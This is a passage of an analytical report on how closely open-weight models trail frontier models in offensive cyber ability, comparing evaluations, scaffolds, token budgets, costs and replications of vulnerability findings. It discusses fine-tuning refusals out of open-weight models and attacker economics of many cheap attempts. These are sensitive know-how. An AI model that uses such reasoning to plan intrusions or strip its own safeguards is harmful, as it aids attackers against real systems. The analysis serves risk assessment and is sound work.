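The estimates also count from the day a developer released or announced a model, which may be some time after the model was finished. Counting from the day the closed model was finished would give a longer lag. CAISI's comparison for DeepSeek V4-Pro covered only publicly released models, so it left out Mythos Preview, which is restricted. Including Mythos Preview would not have changed the eight-month lag, because DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a much older model, but it would probably have shown that the best closed model was further ahead than the chart suggested.

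If both estimates for GLM-5.3 count back from its August announcement, they disagree about whether an open-weight model has caught up with Mythos Preview. CAISI's four months lead back to April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, while Barry's six to seven months lead back to January or February, before the April jump. Anthropic's count of 50 working exploits to 56 supports the shorter lag. So does ExploitBench, where CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57 per cent and GLM-5.3, as cited by the Japanese institute, at about 9.8 of 16 points, or 61 per cent. The GLM-5.3 score takes the best of three attempts at each task, which probably overstates its ability. The Cyber ECI covers many more benchmarks, so GLM-5.3 may have caught up at some kinds of exploit development and not at others.

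### Problems with counting in months

The lag in months can stay the same or shrink while the difference in capability grows. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July, the model was only four months behind by release date, but it scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Its nearest match, Opus 4.6, was released only two months before Mythos Preview, and almost all of the difference appeared between those two releases, from February to April.

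The effect is easier to calculate with time horizons, which measure the longest tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. If the closed models' horizon doubles every D months and open models follow the same path L months behind, the closed models can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. If progress had really sped up that much while the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5, the midpoints of AISI's two ranges, the closed models' advantage would have grown slightly, from 2 times to 2.25 times, even though the lag was almost a third shorter. Lyptus Research's estimate of a 5.7-month lag, reported by The Decoder, is based on time horizons.

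The steps of a cyber range also differ in difficulty. One may need a routine password search and the next an unusual exploit. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps is about 60 per cent of the leading models' 28.5, but that doesn't mean it is 60 per cent as capable. Two models of quite different ability can get stuck at the same hard step, and a small improvement can then take one of them past it and through several easy steps. The range has only 32 steps, so an average of 28.5 leaves little room to measure how much better the next closed model is.

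Most published lags are backward-looking, giving the age of the closed model that the best open model now matches. A developer deciding whether to hold back a new model needs to know how long open models will take to match it. *How far behind are open models?* explains that this can't be measured until an open model catches up. Backward-looking estimates therefore include only the gaps that open models have already closed. In July 2026, nobody could measure how long Mythos Preview's lead would last. If Anthropic's exploit counts are accepted as showing a near match, the lead lasted a little over four months until Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and nearly five until anyone could download it. No open model has yet matched GPT-6 Astra's nine solved scenarios out of ten, and we can't work out how long that will take from GLM-5.3's three out of 13.

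The lag also grows between open-weight releases. When GLM-5.2 came out, it was the best open-weight model and matched a closed model that was four months old. A month later, just before Kimi K3 appeared, GLM-5.2 was still the best, but the closed model was five months old. An estimate made on the day of an open-weight release therefore captures the shortest lag in the cycle, and the average lag attackers face over the year is somewhat longer.

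## Giving the open-weight agent a fair test

Estimates of lag and uplift both assume that the open-weight model had as good a chance to perform well as the closed one. That depends on elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's best performance. Elicitation includes choosing the scaffold and instructions, setting the budget and number of attempts, and sometimes training the model further. An evaluator who puts less effort into eliciting the open-weight baseline than the frontier model will underestimate the baseline and so overstate the frontier model's uplift.

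In the invented example, attackers succeeded 45 per cent of the time with the frontier model and 30 per cent with the best open-weight agent, an uplift of 15 points. If the evaluator had put the open-weight model in a scaffold that didn't suit it, and attackers had succeeded only 20 per cent of the time with it, the measured uplift would have been 25 points. The evaluator could just as easily have understated the uplift. If a token limit had stopped the frontier model early, and attackers had succeeded only 35 per cent of the time with it, the measured uplift would have been 5 points.

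Refusals can cause the opposite error too. In *Open weight models vs frontier models*, the security company Hacktron reports a test on one codebase in which Claude Opus 4.8 found six of 15 vulnerabilities, DeepSeek V4 found eight and GLM-5.2 found seven. Hacktron isn't sure why, but suspects that Opus's safeguards got in the way or that extra reasoning led it to drop real findings. Safeguards would rarely have hindered GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

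### The Princeton study

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker could improve an open-weight agent on a very small budget. The researchers, most of them at Princeton University, tested a coding model with 32 billion parameters on 36 tasks from InterCode-CTF, a set of puzzles from a high-school competition. The agent initially solved 58 per cent of the tasks with one attempt at each. They then allowed eight GPU-hours for adapting it, equivalent to running one high-end AI chip for eight hours, at a cost of less than $36. The best adapted version improved on the initial score by more than 40 per cent in relative terms, solving at least 81 per cent of the tasks.

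The agent had no help from a stronger model or a human expert, so an attacker with little knowledge of security might have achieved the same. But part of the gain came from retrying, because the starting score counts single attempts, while the best adapted score counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The improvement was therefore greatest for targets that an attacker can reset and attack again. The puzzles were also easy by today's standards, and stronger models have since saturated InterCode-CTF.

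Later work supports the point that a single score at a small token budget understates what an agent can do. AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the typical number of tokens. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solvable only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These runs still cost only about $10 on average.

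However, larger token budgets help frontier models too, and often help the newest ones most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a recent frontier model that, with 2.5 million tokens, could complete tasks that would take a human expert about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it could complete tasks that would take an expert about four hours. Older models gained less, so giving every model the same small budget isn't necessarily fair.

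### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues spent less than $36, whereas OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker can train the refusals away and then train the model to do the harmful task better. OpenAI therefore did both to gpt-oss before releasing it, in biology and in cybersecurity, to estimate the worst case.

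*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who has technical expertise and good training infrastructure but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. For the cyber tests, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles and kept a set of professional-level ones for the final test. The trained model did slightly better on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both versions scored below OpenAI's closed model o3. On five cyber ranges, every model scored 0 per cent unless the researchers gave it hints, so the ranges were evidently too hard to show whether gpt-oss was as good as o3 at longer attacks.

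The researchers tried several other ways to improve the cyber scores, but none added more than four percentage points. They explain that the original model never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Most of its failures also came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, and a few hundred more puzzles made little difference.

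They also extrapolated from their results to estimate that gpt-oss, relying on repeated attempts alone, would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75 per cent of the professional puzzles at least once. A well-resourced attacker might manage this while searching open-source code on a private machine, but so many attempts would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

The study compared gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but reports those comparisons only for biology. In cybersecurity, it compared gpt-oss only with o3. The cyber results therefore show that gpt-oss was weaker than a closed model that OpenAI considered well below its threshold for high risk, but not how much gpt-oss added to the open-weight models that attackers could already download.

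Even in biology, the comparison was unequal. OpenAI did not train the rival models to be as dangerous as possible or give them the same tools. The researchers lacked the capacity to repeat the training for every model, and they admit that "we are underestimating their true worst-case capabilities". This error was on the safe side for deciding whether to release gpt-oss, because it made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. But anyone using scores from untuned open-weight models to estimate how long defenders have before attackers catch up would overestimate that time.

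It is hard to know how well OpenAI's result applies to the open-weight models of late 2026. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are much better at long tasks, so specialised training might now improve them more. But Z.ai has already trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, and an outsider may be able to add little. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the highest capability a well-resourced actor could reach by training it further. They also conclude that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one.

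### How much the scaffold matters

An attacker can also improve an agent without training the model, by choosing a better scaffold. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* compared five open-weight models with Claude Opus 4.7. The models had to find a well-known vulnerability in four versions of the same program, ranging from the original source code to a compiled version deliberately made hard to read.

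Iozzo first ran all the models in Claude Code. Every open-weight model except GLM-5.1 did significantly worse than Opus and usually needed more turns to find the vulnerability. Iozzo then ran each model ten times on each version with a scaffold designed to organise the search, which closed most of the gap on the harder versions. GLM-5.1 matched Opus on all four versions. It has the same base model as the weaker GLM-5, so Iozzo concludes that the training a developer adds to a base model matters more than the model's architecture. OpenAI got little from additional cyber training, but Z.ai's changes between the two models were probably much broader than training on hacking puzzles.

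The experiment covered only one vulnerability, and Iozzo warns that the samples are too small for firm statistical conclusions. Giving every model the same scaffold also may not be enough for a fair test, because the scaffold can favour one of them. Anthropic built Claude Code for its own models, and Iozzo's second scaffold still used it underneath, which may have put the other models at a slight disadvantage.

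Other tests suggest that scaffolds matter, though several come from companies that sell them. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) tested how well AI systems detect a common flaw that lets users access other people's data. The scores combine how many flaws a system finds with how often its reports are correct. GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent with a simple prompt and Claude Code scored 32 per cent, while Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53 and 61 per cent. The scaffold seems to have mattered more than the choice between the two models.

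eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges in a test by the software company Graphistry, while Claude Opus solved 35 in Graphistry's own scaffold. That seven-task difference can't be attributed to the model alone. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) goes further and argues that the ability to find serious vulnerabilities lies in the scaffold as well as in frontier models. Its author found previously unknown vulnerabilities with both Claude models and the open-weight GLM-5.1. This shows that a good scaffold can make an open-weight model useful, but not that all models do equally well in it.

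### Complaints about official tests

Some security practitioners complain that official tests understate what open-weight models can do. After UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3, critics in an online discussion suspected that the model had reached the 100-million-token limit on The Last Ones while its scores were still rising. They also argued that the limit was tighter than it sounds, because it counts text that the model rereads at each step. Others replied that closed models would benefit from more tokens too.

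AISI gave the complaint some support by acknowledging that it had probably slightly understated the abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a larger token budget would not necessarily help Kimi K3 catch up, since the newest closed models tend to gain the most from extra tokens. To settle the question, the evaluators would have to run both open-weight and closed models until neither improved.

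An attacker can also use more than one open-weight model. Dualuse's *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* reports that, across ten simulated intrusions, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 often succeeded on different ones. Together they matched Claude Opus 4.7, but with twice the token budget. The comparison may still be fair if we hold money equal rather than tokens, since two cheap models may cost less than one expensive one.

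### Comparing models at equal cost

Attackers pay for computing, so comparing models at equal cost is often more relevant than comparing them at equal token use. AISI calculated the average cost per task for two pairs of models. Each pair had an open-weight model and the older closed model it roughly matched on narrow tasks.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task | Cost ratio |
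|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 45 to 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 2.5 to 1 |

The two ratios differ too much for "open-weight models are cheaper" to be a very useful generalisation. AISI also included only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. These were presumably among the easier ones, so the figures don't measure the cost of solving a task on which the open-weight model usually fails. The figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI used other hosting companies for the open-weight models, so its actual costs may have differed.

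The scaffold also affects costs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a study in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent configurations. An evaluator who compares costs in only one scaffold could therefore make either model look expensive.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Unlike the price per attempt, this includes the cost of failures. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, the cost per success first falls as the budget for each attempt rises, because more attempts succeed. It later rises as agents waste tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. The fairest comparison uses the budget at which each model's cost per success is lowest, which may differ between models.

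### When many cheap attempts can replace a better model

Suppose that a frontier model solves a certain task in 60 per cent of attempts at $12.50 each, and an open-weight agent solves it in 5 per cent of attempts at $0.28 each. The prices are those of AISI's first pair, and the success rates are invented. An attacker can buy 44 open-weight attempts for the price of one frontier attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 44 succeeds is:

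1 − 0.95^44 ≈ 0.90, or 90 per cent.

Although much weaker, the open-weight agent therefore costs less per success, at $5.60 compared with about $21 for the frontier model. Eighteen attempts, costing about $5 in total, would be enough to match the frontier model's 60 per cent success rate. At the prices of AISI's second pair, however, one frontier attempt costs as much as only two open-weight attempts, so the open-weight agent would need a success rate of about 37 per cent per attempt to reach 60 per cent for the same money.

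As with pass@k, extra attempts help much less if the agent can't solve most of the tasks at all. If its 5 per cent average came from solving a tenth of the tasks half the time, 44 attempts at every task would raise its score to only 10 per cent. Kimi K3's results suggest that extra attempts would help on some tests but do little on others. It succeeded in one of ten runs of The Last Ones, so ten runs with it might achieve about as much as one with a leading model. But it never fully exploited any of the vulnerabilities in ExploitBench, and there is little reason to think ten times as many attempts would have changed that.

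Many short attempts are also a poor substitute for one long one. AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so 30 separate attempts of one million tokens each would all have failed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing a budget among parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the agent's earlier changes to its environment persist. The paper tested this on software and mathematics tasks, but an agent's changes also persist during a network intrusion.

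Cheap attempts also lose much of their value when the attacker can't tell which one succeeded. A CTF has a flag and a working exploit has a visible effect, so checking them costs almost nothing. But an agent that searches a large program may report a plausible vulnerability that doesn't exist. If an expert charges $100 for the hour it takes to check each report, and one in 20 of the open-weight agent's reports is correct, each success costs about $2,000, nearly all of it for checking. The frontier model's cost per success is about $190, so the open-weight agent is more than ten times as expensive, although it was almost four times cheaper when checking was free.

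Detection changes the comparison in a similar way. Suppose that each failed attempt has a 20 per cent chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. If p is the success rate per attempt, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability:

p / (p + 0.2 × (1 − p))

This gives 88 per cent for the frontier model and 21 per cent for the open-weight agent, whatever the attacker's budget. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues make the same distinction between targets that an attacker can reset, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, and live systems that lock an account after repeated failures. They recommend assessing the risk separately for each.

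An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they attack can partly avoid this problem by moving to another target after each failure. With a 5 per cent success rate, 44 attempts on 44 similar organisations would produce about two intrusions on average. Cheap open-weight agents may therefore substitute well for frontier models in indiscriminate crime, but poorly in attacks on a particular, well-defended target.

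### What a fair comparison should report

Readers can judge whether a comparison was fair only if the evaluator reports how each model was set up. Official guidance on this is still developing. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), an international best-practice document, leaves the design of agent scaffolds to other guidance.

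McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing models over a wide range of matched budgets and reporting the whole curve, which shows what attackers could do with little money or a lot. AISI asks evaluators to state their limits on tokens, turns, time and spending. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues suggest raising the number of attempts and the length of each until scores stop improving, and showing that they have stopped. If scores are still rising, they give only a lower bound on the model's ability.

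In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the model on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends, and reproduced Z.ai's reported scores on two benchmarks to rule out configuration errors. It also gave open and closed models the same basic scaffold and token budgets. Checks like these might have caught the problem in the Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3. A shared scaffold can still favour one model, so a good comparison would also test each model in the scaffold that suits it best, and report how much effort went into finding it.

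Equal effort in further training is the hardest condition to meet. CAISI modified none of the models, which treated them equally but left out modifications that attackers can make only with open weights. OpenAI trained only its own model. Tse and colleagues would instead compare an open-weight model, trained to perform as well as possible, with a closed model as its developer deploys it, safeguards included. That is closer to an attacker's real choice, but the result depends on both the models' abilities and the strength of the safeguards. An evaluator who wants to know how much more capable the frontier model is should give both models the same further training, or none. If the aim is to measure what the frontier model's release would add for attackers, the evaluator should train the open-weight model and test the frontier model with its safeguards and, in case they fail, without them.

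## Repeating frontier findings with open-weight models

Unequal test conditions also affect a simpler kind of evidence. When a company credits a frontier model with finding a vulnerability, other researchers sometimes give the same code to an open-weight model to see whether it finds the flaw too. If it does, attackers may not have needed the frontier model to find it. Such replications are cheap and use real software, but the researchers already know where the vulnerability is, and some of that knowledge tends to influence the test.

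In April 2026, Anthropic published a technical post describing previously unknown vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Two of them became the usual test cases. The first, a 17-year-old bug in the operating system FreeBSD, is a common type of mistake and fairly easy to recognise in the right piece of code. The second, a 27-year-old bug in the related system OpenBSD, is much subtler.

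### AISLE's test of the showcase flaws

AISLE, a security company, runs an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by its founder Stanislav Fort, reports that AISLE gave eight cheap models the function containing the FreeBSD flaw, explained what the function was for, and asked them to check it for vulnerabilities. Each model had a single request and no tools. All eight flagged the flaw, including a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

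The eight models were not all small or open-weight. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is closed. Still, if such a tiny model can recognise the flaw in isolation, an attacker who has already found the right function probably doesn't need a frontier model to notice the flaw.

Fort graded the models' answers on the OpenBSD flaw from A+ to F. A larger version of gpt-oss recovered the whole chain of reasoning and Kimi K2 recovered part of it, while the other six missed essential steps. Qwen3 32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but classified the OpenBSD code as secure. In a third test, on a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't, several small open-weight models did better than many larger closed ones. Fort calls this uneven pattern "jagged" and argues that a company's advantage comes more from the system it builds around a model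 than from the model itself.

AISLE sells such a system, so it benefits if customers believe this. In June it claimed that its product was already outperforming Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But Fort acknowledged the limits of the April test. The models received the relevant function, often with hints about what to consider, so he describes their results as an upper bound on how they would do in an unaided search. They also explained how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but AISLE did not ask them to build or run an exploit. Fort thinks Mythos Preview is almost certainly very capable and claims only that its skill at finding vulnerabilities is less exclusive than Anthropic's announcement suggested.

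### The search problem and false alarms

Showing a model the right function removes most of the search. FreeBSD's kernel has about 7.5 million lines of code in 35,000 files, and an attacker doesn't know which files contain a flaw, if any do. Anthropic reported spending just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs over OpenBSD's code. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

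AISLE's first result also did not account for false alarms. A program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would have scored eight out of eight on the FreeBSD function. After a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired function, Fort gave six models both versions, three times each. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs and the repaired one in 12. Only the larger gpt-oss model was right on both versions every time.

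False alarms matter far more in a whole codebase than in a single function. If one function in 1,000 contains a real flaw, and a model flags every flawed function but also two-thirds of the sound ones, it would raise 666 false alarms for each real flaw. At $100 for an expert to check each report, finding the real flaw would cost about $66,700. If the model flagged only 1 per cent of the sound functions, it would raise about ten false alarms and the cost would be around $1,100. The rate on ordinary code is probably well below two-thirds, because recently repaired functions look more like vulnerable ones than ordinary functions do. But AISLE's original test could not have distinguished a model that flags two-thirds of sound functions from one that flags 1 per cent.

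### Semgrep's test with whole files

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test closer to Anthropic's procedure. Anthropic's scaffold ranks a project's files by how likely they are to contain interesting flaws and starts the model on the most promising ones. Semgrep therefore gave each model the whole file containing the flaw and asked it to find the vulnerability. It tested three closed models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two that it classes as open-source (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus). It ran each model eight times on each flaw.

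None of these 80 runs produced a fully correct answer. GPT-5.4 came closest on the FreeBSD file. In two of its eight runs, it gave the right function as its main finding, with part of the explanation. Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven runs, but only after naming a different problem. On the OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 missed the flaw in every run. Qwen 3.6 Plus mentioned the right function in all eight runs but made it the main finding only once.

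Semgrep then repeated the test, giving the models only the relevant function. Opus 4.6 now described at least two of the OpenBSD flaw's three components in all eight runs. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also explained part of the FreeBSD flaw every time, and Qwen 3.6 Plus did so in six runs. These single-function results are better than Semgrep suggests when it concludes that no model found the flaws without "extremely revealing hints". A skilled attacker who knew the right function and most of the mechanism could probably work out the rest.

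Eight runs are also too few to show that a model can't find a flaw. A model that succeeds on 31 per cent of its attempts would fail eight times in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05). Semgrep did not run Mythos Preview on the same files either. If Mythos Preview had also failed in most groups of eight runs, the other models' failures would be weak evidence of a gap between them. Semgrep has a commercial interest in its conclusion that models work better when conventional software first picks out suspicious code, because it sells code scanning.

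Another security company got very different results from two of the same models. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* argues that the abilities Anthropic described were already publicly available. Vidoc's workflow split files into sections before the model examined them. The summary *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, and that Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three. In Semgrep's test, Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight whole-file runs. The difference presumably comes from the scaffold, the instructions or the scoring. Both models are closed, so Vidoc's results don't show what an open-weight agent could do, but they do show that comparing one model's score in Semgrep's test with another's in Vidoc's would be misleading.

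### AISLE's scan of a whole kernel

AISLE answered the objection about search before Semgrep published its test. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that shows a cheap model every file in a codebase, one at a time, and then has a model review the reports. Fort argues that enough cheap attempts can compensate for a less intelligent model, because the cheap model can be run on the whole codebase.

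He first tested the scanner on the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw, using three open-weight models and three closed ones from OpenAI. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. The open-weight models found it in six of their nine runs, including all three by the larger gpt-oss model. On the repaired file, the six models reported the flaw in only one of 18 runs, an improvement on 12 of 18. This test counted only false reports of that flaw, not other false alarms in the file.

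AISLE then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel for ten hours. This was a real search, but it used OpenAI's small, closed GPT-5.4 nano rather than an open-weight model. Hundreds of reports passed the automatic review. Fort's team sorted them by the scanner's confidence and examined only the top 30 to 40, with help from coding assistants. Several were real bugs. FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed at least one when Fort wrote, and their security team was investigating another that had apparently been in the code for 26 years. Open-weight models later found that bug in most runs when AISLE gave them the file containing it.

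This is much better evidence of discovery than the original test, because nobody knew about the 26-year-old bug beforehand. It doesn't show that a cheap model would have made Mythos Preview's discoveries. To find the FreeBSD flaw in a full scan, the scanner would have had to flag it and rank it above nearly all of the hundreds of other reports. Fort reports no success on the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and the scanner reliably found only a handful of 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's own product had discovered in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. He says model use for the two kernel scans and all the tests cost under $100 in total, which excludes the cost of having people check the reports.

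### Epoch AI's assessment and the curl result

In its June 2026 assessment, Epoch AI was much surer of Mythos Preview's seven-month jump in exploit development than of any advance in discovery. GPT-5.5 was also ahead of trend in exploit development, by about three months (uncertainty range 1 to 5 months).

Some of the public disagreement arose because people were discussing different versions of Mythos Preview. Several evaluators had tested an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 at hacking. The version that defenders received in April was considerably stronger. Some of the benchmarks in those comparisons were also nearly saturated.

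For discovery, Epoch AI had to rely mostly on reports from organisations that used the model. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. But Anthropic had given these organisations free credits, and Palo Alto Networks was describing several companies' models. The credits also make it unclear how much of that spring's rise in recorded vulnerabilities was due to the model itself.

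Anthropic's private benchmark gives a more direct comparison, although it tests exploitation as well as discovery. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7 per cent of cases, compared with 61.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. The lead is clear but fairly modest for a model whose discoveries had caused such alarm.

The curl project's experience supports the same conclusion. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl before Mythos Preview scanned it in May and found a single low-severity vulnerability. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had.

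Epoch AI reasonably took this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at discovery, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The earlier tools searched code that still had many flaws, while Mythos Preview searched it after those tools had been used to remove hundreds of bugs. A fair comparison would run every tool on the same old version of curl with the same budget. A new model may also have much more to find in code audited less thoroughly than curl.

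Discovery and exploit development are also hard to separate completely, because a model that can build a working exploit can use it to prove that a suspected vulnerability is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms. An open-weight model that noticed the same flaws but couldn't prove them would leave an attacker with far more checking to do, even if both models had the same discovery score.

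### Exploits built from published fixes

Two later studies tested exploit development rather than discovery. When developers fix a flaw in an open-source program, they often publish the fixed code days or weeks before users receive the update. During this period, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw and attack users who haven't updated. Specialists used to need weeks to do this.

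*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study for Anthropic, tested Claude models on 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of them, Opus 4.8 for two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for one each. Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. The fixes were released to users a median of 19 days after they were published.

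The models' results were much closer at an earlier stage, when they only had to make the old version crash. Mythos Preview managed this for 14 of the 18 fixes and Opus 4.8 for 11. This supports Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview's advantage lay mainly in turning known weaknesses into attacks. Opus 4.8 is a poor stand-in for the best open-weight model of late 2026, though, since GLM-5.3 scored well above it on ExploitBench in the Japanese institute's test.

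In October, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model broke into all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

| | Xiao and colleagues | Ament and colleagues |
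|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
| Target | Firefox's JavaScript engine alone | The complete browser |
| Starting information | One relevant fix at a time | Public information, from which the model had to pick useful fixes |
| Limit per attempt | 3 million tokens at each stage | 48 hours |
| Successes | 8 of 18 fixes | 6 of 6 releases |
| Cost per success | Not reported for Firefox | About $1,000 |

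It would be a mistake to conclude that GLM-5.3, with 100 per cent, is better than Mythos Preview, with 44 per cent. Mythos Preview had to exploit particular fixes, but GLM-5.3 could choose whichever suited it and needed only one attack per release. Suppose that a model can exploit 44 per cent of fixes and that a release offers five to choose from. If its chances on each are independent, it will be able to exploit at least one with probability:

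1 − (1 − 0.44)^5 ≈ 0.95, or 95 per cent.

Even a model that can exploit two fixes in 18, like Opus 4.8, would have about a 90 per cent chance of exploiting at least one fix in a release with 20. Models with very different success rates per fix could therefore all succeed on every release.

In other respects GLM-5.3 had the harder task. It had to recognise which changes were relevant to security and get past the protections of the complete browser, which Mythos Preview did not face. Against the most recent versions it also needed a separate, unpublished vulnerability. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model found that vulnerability again by itself in every attempt. Several of the attacks depended on it, so the six successes are not independent evidence. Epoch AI reported the vulnerability to Mozilla, which fixed it in the release of 27 October.

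The costs are not comparable either. Anthropic's average of about $2,000 per exploit is for eight attacks on Windows, where the model had no source code. Epoch AI's $1,000 excludes the work of preparing the experiment. In total, Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, or more than $16,000 per release, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker might not need all of that, but would probably have to pay for some failed experiments.

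Neither study measures how much Mythos Preview adds for someone who already has GLM-5.3. Xiao and colleagues tested only Claude models, two months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's result still changes the baseline, because an attacker can now do this kind of work with a model that is free to download. If GLM-5.3 succeeds on every Firefox release, a frontier model can't raise that success rate and could only make attacks faster, cheaper or more reliable.

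Chrome would be a more useful target for comparing the two models because GLM-5.3 failed to break into it in similar tests that cost about $100,000. A frontier model's success with the same information and budget would be good evidence of an advantage over GLM-5.3. Epoch AI does not treat the failure as proof that Chrome is safe from open-weight agents, since GLM-5.3 with better instructions, or a stronger open-weight model, might succeed.

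### What a replication must hold constant

A replication is evidence about marginal uplift only if both models start with the same information. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in every run when Semgrep gave it the file, but explained most of the flaw in every run when Semgrep gave it the function instead. Comparing an open-weight model that is given the function with a frontier model that searches the kernel would therefore largely measure the value of knowing where to look. The famous flaws and their fixes are also now public, so in later replications a model that finished training after April 2026 may be recalling them from its training data.

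The budget has to be the same too, and it should include failed runs and the time people spend checking reports. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a post from the security company Dualuse, comes closer to this. Dualuse gave GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 the same ten simulated targets, based on vulnerabilities its own researchers had found, and the same token budgets of 5 million and 25 million. GLM-5.1 did better, though ten targets is a small sample.

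Scoring can distort a comparison even when models examine the same code. In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, Evans, Paxton-Fear and colleagues tested models on the same kind of data-access flaw as Semgrep's test of GLM-5.2. Mythos found only 20 of 144 confirmed flaws, although 80 per cent of its reports were correct. An open-weight model beat it on both measures for $4.29 a run. But, as Semgrep acknowledges, Mythos ran inside a product set up to look for many kinds of flaw, and an AI judge graded its reports while the other models' reports were matched automatically. Its low score may reflect the product's settings as much as the model's ability.

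The choice of flaws depends on what the researchers want to know. Testing an open-weight model only on flaws that Mythos Preview found is an unfair way to compare their discovery abilities, because it ignores anything the open-weight model finds that Mythos Preview missed. For measuring marginal uplift, though, the frontier model's findings are the right place to start. Suppose that in the same code a frontier model finds 40 flaws and an open-weight agent finds 30, of which 25 are the same. The totals differ by 10, but an attacker who already runs the open-weight agent would gain 15 new flaws from the frontier model. Researchers could estimate that number by checking how many flaws in a random sample of the 40 the open-weight agent finds without hints. The few flaws that Anthropic chose to publicise are not a random sample, and they may be much harder or easier to find than the rest.

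## Comparisons with human professionals and teams

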